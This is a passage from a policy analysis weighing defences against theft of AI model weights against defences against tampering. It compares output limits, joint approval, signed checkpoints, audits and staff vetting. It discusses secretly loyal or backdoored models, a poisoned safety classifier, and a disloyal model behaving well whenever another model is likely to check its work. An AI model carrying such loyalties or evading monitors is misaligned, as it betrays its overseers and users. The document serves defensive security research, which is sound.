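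Theft could make the race worse in a way that also helps tamperers. Anthropic has found that Claude's working sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, so a company could move much faster by removing people from the process. Pistillo and colleagues argue that with each step towards full automation, the remaining human steps hold a company back more, and that competition makes companies less willing to accept this. A company that had just lost its lead to a thief would have even more reason to remove people, and might automate the reviews in which somebody could have noticed a secret loyalty.

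### Checking one company's model against another's

If one company's model has a secret loyalty, that is little reason to expect the same loyalty in another company's model, because someone has to plant each one separately. Banerjee suggests that a government worried about one model could have Claude, Gemini and GPT work on the same problem and check one another's answers. Cross-checking would be less useful against accidental misalignment, which might affect every company's models for the same technical reasons.

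Davidson thinks two separate companies would provide much of the benefit. Each could audit the other's models, and in the armed forces one company's AI could control a robot while the other's could shut it down. However, the companies would have to be independent at every stage of development. For example, two weapons makers would not be independent if both used AI from the same company to design their products.

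Two compromised models would not necessarily protect each other either. If one was loyal to an American executive and the other to a foreign government, each might serve its principal by exposing the other. This check fails when both models serve the same principal or principals who cooperate.

Suppose a foreign state has a 10% chance of compromising any given company's model. If the chances are independent, it has a 1% chance of compromising two companies' models and a 0.1% chance of compromising three. But suppose the state has a 3% chance of infiltrating a contractor that supplies training data to all the companies, and that this accounts for part of each company's 10%. The state then has about a 3.5% chance of compromising two companies' models and about a 3.0% chance of compromising three. A third company adds little protection unless the companies stop sharing the contractor.

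Models from unconnected companies will sometimes disagree for innocent reasons, so a disagreement does not prove disloyalty. A disloyal model could also behave well whenever another company's model was likely to check its work. Forethought's agenda warns that attackers can compromise monitoring systems too, so defenders may need to get these systems from an independent source.

Cross-checking works best when the models are about equally capable. If one company pulled far ahead, its competitors' models might not understand its work well enough to find a subtle flaw. Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead as AI speeds up its own development, and therefore doubts that cross-checking will be enough on its own. Pistillo and colleagues quote a similar prediction from the industry, that an early advantage could grow "into a durable lead in AI itself". This prediction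 may be overstated, because AI companies have an interest in telling investors that leads will last, and because distillation and theft help competitors catch up. Still, a government that waits until one company is far ahead may find that nobody else can check that company's models.

### Fewer thieves, but fewer witnesses

Better protection against theft could prolong the leader's advantage by stopping competitors from copying its models. It can also change who holds power inside the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), from Apollo Research, which later published *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, warns that privileged access to internal AI could lead to "undetected and unconstrained power concentration". Executives could cite security as a reason to keep the most powerful models to themselves.

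Each person with access to a model could steal its weights, but could also witness tampering. To cover both, we can extend Nevo's calculation about trust, keeping the 2% chance that each person steals the weights and adding a 5% chance that each notices and reports an executive who tampers with them. This again assumes that people act independently.

| People with access | Chance that at least one steals | Chance that at least one reports the executive |
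|---|---|---|
| 300 | 99.8% | More than 99.9% |
| 50 | 64% | 92% |
| 10 | 18% | 40% |

Cutting access from 50 people to 10 makes theft much less likely but gives the executive a better than even chance of escaping notice. The 5% figure is invented, and real witnesses might stay silent together for fear of losing their jobs.

A company can avoid the trade-off by separating permission to copy the weights from permission to inspect its work. The calculation is based on the assumption that the same people have both. For example, a company could let 300 people examine the training code, data and logs but only ten handle the complete weights file. Strict protection against theft helps a tampering executive mainly when the company is equally secretive about everything else.

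Some secrecy between teams makes tampering harder. If the people who train a model can read the code for its loyalty tests, they can train it to pass them, so Davidson favours keeping the training and testing teams apart. This protects against a rogue team but not against an executive with authority over both.

Automation will probably reduce the number of employees who could notice something wrong, even if security rules do not. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a scenario from Anthropic in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Such a company would have at least 99% fewer potential witnesses, and its leaders would choose which of the remaining employees could look. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want human teams to keep control of separate stages of development even after AI can do all the work, and want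 the security rules to bind senior executives too.

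## Which defences serve against both, and how to divide the effort

A developer has to stop the weights from getting out to prevent theft, and stop bad data and unauthorised changes from getting in to prevent tampering. Some measures help with both, because a thief and a tamperer often need the same passwords and servers, but others help with only one.

### Keeping the weights in

A limit on outgoing data is the most dependable defence against theft over a network, because it works even if nobody notices the intruder. It also restricts legitimate work. A limit of one gigabyte a day allows about 250 million tokens of text. Split among 30,000 AI agents, roughly the number Anthropic had working in August 2026, that is about 8,300 tokens each, the length of a long magazine article. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to reduce outgoing data, such as deleting a model's written reasoning before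 its answer leaves the isolated area. But they warn that training one model across several sites may become infeasible, because each isolated area has to be in a single facility and larger transfers have to go by encrypted disk.

A popular public service could not run under such a limit. Nevo estimates that ChatGPT produced at least 100 billion bits (12.5 gigabytes) of answers a day in 2024. With a limit that high, a thief who controlled the whole connection could copy two terabytes in 160 days. Output limits therefore work better for models a company uses internally than for models it sells to millions of people.

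Letting fewer people read the weights requires no new hardware, but it slows researchers whose experiments depend on them. It can also leave fewer people able to notice if an executive tampers with the weights.

Special hardware can protect the weights while a chip is using them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes confidential computing, which runs a model in an isolated part of the processor that even the server's administrators cannot read. The chip can also sign a record of the code it is running so that outsiders can check it. But today's chips fall short of what SL5 requires. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for part of this isolation, and commercial designs aren't meant to stop physical attacks.

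Gekker and colleagues also want somebody to build a "secure weight module", a sealed device that would store the weights and run the model, with only a narrow interface to the outside. One proposed design keeps the weights in memory that can be written only once, so the module would prevent edits as well as theft. But it would protect a poisoned model just as well as a clean one. It is also years away, as firms estimate that developing the tamper resistance alone, to a standard that would withstand state attackers, would take 18 months to four years.

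### Controlling what changes

Banerjee and Aarne want several people to approve each deployment of a new model, and someone independent to confirm that the deployed weights match the approved ones. The draft SL5 standard requires two people for sensitive operations on the weights, including at least one from the most thoroughly vetted group. If exporting the weights counts as a sensitive operation, the rule also helps against theft.

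The rule works much better if employees cannot choose their partners. Suppose each of 50 employees independently has a 2% chance of being disloyal. Both members of a random pair would be disloyal one time in 2,500. But if one employee is disloyal, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the other 49 is too, and the first might find that person. Rotating the pairs makes it harder for them to work together. The second person also has to understand the change, because an approver who signs everything delays the work without making it safer.

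Signing the weights takes little effort by comparison. The Coalition for Secure AI lists it among six minimum controls, and recommends signing at every checkpoint and verifying the signatures before deployment. Hashing a two-terabyte file at two gigabytes a second takes about 17 minutes. Signatures are less useful between checkpoints, because training keeps changing the weights and there is no fixed version to compare them with.

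Developers can protect approved training data in a similar way, by keeping it on write-once drives, storing copies at separate sites and requiring joint approval for any change. These measures stop an insider from adding poisoned examples after approval, but they do not remove any that were already in the data.

Provenance records help after an attack. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the address and collection time of each web page, every filter applied to the data, and which model wrote each piece of synthetic data. Keeping a complete history of the weights would be much more expensive. If a run had 100,000 steps and the developer saved two terabytes at each, the snapshots would fill 200 petabytes. This defence against tampering could also make theft easier, because every late snapshot would be another nearly finished model to steal.

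Reproducible training would let an auditor repeat part of a run and check that it produces the same weights, though making this practical needs more research. It could expose an insider who secretly altered a checkpoint or added undeclared data, but it could not reveal poison in data that the developer had approved. If a tamperer altered one of 100 equal segments of a run, rerunning five at random would take 5% of the original computation and have a 5% chance of including the altered one.

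### Checking the model and the people

Banerjee and Aarne recommend auditing a model after pre-training, throughout post-training and at the end. Early audits would save money if they worked, because the developer could discard a compromised model before paying for the rest of its training. Current auditing methods can miss well-hidden behaviour, so Banerjee and Aarne also recommend AI control, a set of methods for using a model safely even if somebody has compromised it. A company might give the model only narrow tasks, run it in an isolated environment and have a second system monitor it.

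An attacker may also target the monitor. Bowers and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a safety classifier, a model that screens another model's conversations, with only 32 poisoned examples. The change weakened the classifier so little that testers would probably not have noticed.

Vetting helps prevent both attacks, because the same employee might steal the weights or alter them. The SL5 draft sorts staff into five tiers and includes interviews with the most trusted employees and their references. Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that any private company can vet people well enough to stop a leading intelligence agency. Government clearance is more thorough, but Thiergart considers the US process too slow for AI companies, which also employ many people who are not US citizens.

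The ratings below are judgements about how much each measure helps when it works as intended.

| Defence | Theft | Changes to finished weights | Poisoned training data | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on outgoing data | Strong over a network | None | None | Restricts public services and training across sites |
| Restricted read access | Strong | Some: makes a convincing swap harder to build | None | Slower research, possibly fewer witnesses |
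| Approval by several people | Some, if it covers exports | Strong | Some, for private data | Delay and reviewers' time |
| Signed checkpoints | None | Strong | None | Small |
| Hardware-protected weights | Strong | Strong on the protected machine | None | Years of chip development |
| Tamper-resistant data stores | None | None | Some: prevents changes after approval | Storage, less flexible data work |
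| Provenance records | None | Some: helps find a clean version | Some: helps trace the poison | Record-keeping |
| Reproducible training | None | Some: exposes changes made during training | Some: exposes undeclared data | Research, repeated computation |
| Model audits | None | Some | Some | Computation, experts and access |
| Vetting of staff | Some | Some | Some, for insiders | Slow hiring, loss of privacy |

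### Secure against thieves, open to tamperers

A hypothetical company meets RAND's SL4, which concerns only theft. Twenty vetted employees can read the weights, and an alarm sounds if an unusual amount of data leaves the network.

An engineer who maintains the data filters can loosen one so that poisoned examples reach the next training run, even without permission to read the weights. A contractor who writes sample conversations can add the poison directly. A stranger can publish text for the company's web crawler to collect, without breaking into anything. An alarm that detects copying of the weights would not go off in any of these cases. The company could also restrict who can read the weights file while leaving many employees able to overwrite it.

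Security against theft still does a lot to prevent tampering, because both attacks often begin with a break-in. A RAND tool lists monitoring for unauthorised access, with a plan for responding to it, as a control against both model stealing and model poisoning.

Some secrets need protecting mainly because they would help a tamperer. For this reason, Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep their data filters confidential. They suggest dividing the work so that nobody who builds one filter understands the whole system. They accept that this could make the filters worse and give a few researchers too much power. Thiergart adds that a rival who steals a company's training methods can plan better-informed sabotage.

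### Comparing the next unit of effort

Someone deciding where to spend the next $10 million needs to know how much risk each option would remove, rather than the total danger from theft or tampering. Theft could be the greater danger, but if the company has already taken the cheap precautions against it, spending the money on preventing tampering could remove more risk.

Suppose theft is expected to do 100 units of harm and tampering 40. All the numbers in this table are invented.

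| Next $10 million | Cut in theft risk | Cut in tampering risk | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter output limits | 3% | 0% | 3.0 |
| Research on finding poisoned data | 0% | 6% | 2.4 |
| Joint approval and vetting | 2% | 5% | 4.0 |

Joint approval and vetting come first here, although they are not the best option against either attack alone. Once the company has them, investing the same amount in them again might prevent only one more unit of harm, so output limits would become the best choice. Research on poisoned data would become a better choice than output limits if the expected harm from tampering rose above 50. A company's priorities can therefore change even if it still considers the same attack worse.

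Gekker and colleagues use a related formula to rank security projects:

cost-effectiveness = importance / (effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

The last term assumes that a new project will share the credit equally with those already under way. If nine groups were working on theft and one on tampering, it would divide a new theft project's value by ten and a new tampering project's by two. If both projects took the same effort, the theft project would have to be five times as important to get the same score. This favours neglected problems, perhaps too much, since a problem may be neglected because nobody knows how to make progress on it.

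### Three ways to divide the effort

The best argument for putting theft first is that money can buy defences against it that are known to work. An output limit stops a thief even if nobody recognises the attack, whereas Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique for detecting inductive backdoors, Phantom Transfer or subliminal learning. A stolen copy also cannot be recovered. Secure buildings and chips take years to prepare, so a company that waits may not have them in time.

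In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the AI policy researcher Brundage supports part of this case by arguing that preventing theft is hard but sometimes worthwhile, and that weights are a good target for protection. But Brundage is answering people who think states can't be stopped from stealing weights, which is different from ranking theft above tampering. The argument is also weaker at the highest security levels. RAND's SL5 attacker has up to 100 times the budget of its SL4 attacker, so the last improvements may be extremely expensive.

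Banerjee and Aarne come closest to putting integrity on a par with confidentiality. They want the same standards to cover both, partly so that companies do not have to follow competing frameworks. They argue that integrity has been neglected and that governments are starting to rely heavily on AI. Timing also supports their case, because a company that does not record where its training data came from may be unable to reconstruct this after an attack, so delay can do permanent harm for integrity too.

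If AI research speeds up, Thiergart's worry about sabotage strengthens the case for spending equally on defences against tampering and theft. Thiergart thinks a country whose project was sabotaged at the critical moment might never catch up, even if the delay lasted only weeks. This is speculative, because nobody knows how large an advantage such a delay would give a rival. Equal spending also may not produce equal protection while the hardest detection problems remain unsolved.

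Nobody seems to have published a full argument for putting shared defences first, but one is easy to make. A company can adopt vetting and joint approval without deciding which attack is worse. These measures may also help against misaligned AI, since Thiergart and colleagues say that defences against it overlap substantially with defences against states. But this approach offers no further guidance once the shared defences are in place and the company still faces poisoned web pages and a determined intelligence agency.

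A company's starting point probably matters more than which of these positions it takes. If hundreds of employees can read and overwrite the weights, shared defences are the obvious place to begin. The decision is harder for a company that has already restricted that access.

### What researchers want governments and companies to do

Banerjee and Aarne make four recommendations to the US government. The first is to run exercises in which expert teams attack AI companies that have agreed to take part. Intelligence agencies would try to break into the infrastructure, while specialist firms would get access to a replica of the training system and try to subvert a model. The attackers would start with every advantage and lose some in each round, which would show how much access an attack requires.

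This is modelled on Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which a team from the National Security Agency used only publicly available tools to simulate attacks on US infrastructure and military networks. The exercise exposed serious weaknesses and contributed to the creation of US Cyber Command. Banerjee and Aarne propose a pilot with one or two willing companies, and suggest that participation could become mandatory for some companies by the third year. They are unsure how to test poisoning in pre-training, because a realistic test might ruin a very expensive model.

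They would also have NIST write voluntary standards for both confidentiality and integrity, including ways for a company to prove to users which model and system prompt they are using. A new centre for sharing information would bring together AI developers, data-centre operators and security agencies, with legal protection so that competitors could discuss poisoning attacks without breaching antitrust law. Research agencies such as DARPA and IARPA would hire three programme managers, for detecting subversion, securing infrastructure and controlling untrusted AI.

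The exercises look especially valuable because they would supply some of the numbers needed to decide how to divide the effort. A government might learn, for instance, that ten people with insider access can poison a model in a month but cannot steal one.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, recommends that developers treat the integrity of training as a security problem, test models for loyalty to particular people and organisations, and check every request for access to the training systems, including requests from executives. It also recommends that governments buy AI from several companies and get their testing tools from an independent source.

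Gekker and colleagues cover AI security more widely. For their July 2026 agenda, 14 workshop participants helped score the importance of possible projects, and seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take. These are some of the results.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness | Attack it mainly addresses (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage | 46.9 | 0.18 | Both |
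| Confidential computing | 42.7 | 0.02 | Theft |
| Audits of AI companies and systems | 36.8 | 1.74 | Both |
| Tamper-proof hardware for weights | 35.5 | 0.03 | Theft |
| Technical security standards | 32.5 | 0.54 | Both |
| Government-backed staff vetting | 24.2 | 0.48 | Both |

The shared measures score far better on cost-effectiveness than the two hardware projects, which is some support for doing them first, but the scores are rough. The researchers converted a rating of 4 out of 5 into 10 points and a 5 into 100. With 14 people scoring, one person moving from 4 to 5 would raise the average by 6.4 points, more than half the gap between the first and tenth most important projects. Three of the authors also work for Irregular, which sells security audits, though RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. None of the 18 final priorities is specifically about finding poisoned data, so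 the agenda does not directly compare work on theft with work on tampering.

Deterrence, the most important project on the list, would use threats such as sanctions to discourage attacks that defences might not stop. Banerjee also treats deterrence as the realistic goal in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, and argues that catching one attempt may be enough to stop that attacker from trying again. An employee who is caught can be fired and prosecuted, but a foreign state is harder to exclude. Penalties won't deter either of them from tampering if they expect nobody to discover it.

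Companies may not pay for all of this themselves. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone will not secure AI systems, although companies have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property. If those incentives are too weak to prevent theft, the incentive to look for a hidden backdoor is probably even weaker.

### What a security level for integrity would measure

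RAND's levels use a clear criterion for failure, that the attacker gets a usable copy of the weights. Banerjee and Aarne propose integrity levels for the same classes of attacker, but these need a different criterion. It might be based on how much an attacker with a given budget could change a model's behaviour before anyone noticed.

To answer that, an assessor would have to look at everything that shapes the model. A company might sign its weights correctly and still buy unchecked data from a contractor, so its level should reflect the weakest of these inputs. If the company trains on synthetic data, its level also depends on the model that produced the data.

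An integrity level would also have to cover past security. Improving security immediately makes even an old model harder to steal, but it does not remove poison that somebody added last year. A company might therefore reach SL4 for integrity while its current model, trained under weaker rules, did not qualify.

Assessors could measure parts of this directly, such as how many people would have to conspire to change the training data, or how long the company takes to restore a trusted version of a model. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest planting known malicious samples to check that the filters catch them. If a filter caught all of 300 such samples, the assessor could be about 95% confident that it missed fewer than 1% of samples of that kind. Showing that it missed fewer than 0.1% would take about 3,000. Neither test would show much about how the filter handles a new kind of poison, so a certificate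 should list the attacks the assessors tried.

Gekker and colleagues want researchers to check whether different assessors reach the same result, and whether organisations with good scores suffer fewer incidents. The second check could be misleading for hidden tampering, because a company that never looks for backdoors won't report any.

### Giving auditors access without giving away the model

Auditors looking for tampering need access that security against theft restricts, such as permission to inspect the weights, search the training data and read the logs. Under the draft SL5 standard, a visitor without the highest clearance would need a constant escort in secure areas, and nobody could run new code on the weights until it had been tested and signed. If every approval took a day, an auditor who wanted to run 40 experiments, each based on the results of the last, would spend eight working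 weeks waiting. A secure weight module could be worse for auditors, since its narrow interface might hide the internal activity they need to see.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two or more inspectors full-time at each operating reactor, and Gekker and colleagues suggest that assessments of AI companies could follow this example. Resident auditors would have regular access and could watch a training run as it happened, which occasional visitors could not.

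Resident auditors would also add some risk of theft. If six auditors had the means to steal the weights and each had a 2% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would steal them would be 11%. At 0.1% each, it would be 0.6%. But auditors do not need permission to take a copy away. A company could let them run any code they liked on a separate copy of the model, behind a strict output limit. The auditors could then neither remove the weights nor alter the version that serves users, and their written findings would easily fit within the limit.

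Deciding who controls publication is harder. A company has a good reason to delay a report that reveals a backdoor's trigger, because attackers could use the trigger before the company replaced the model, but an executive who had ordered the backdoor could give the same reason. Gekker and colleagues accept safeguards for confidential information, such as security-cleared assessors and different levels of disclosure, but do not want companies to use confidentiality to limit the scope of an audit. For tampering, that means auditors should be able to examine the training data and the executives' access, and someone outside the executives' control should rule on disputed redactions.

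The auditors need checking too. If the same auditors worked for several companies, an attacker who recruited one of them might learn how each company looks for tampering. Gekker and colleagues recommend rotating auditors and giving the government authority to make spot checks.
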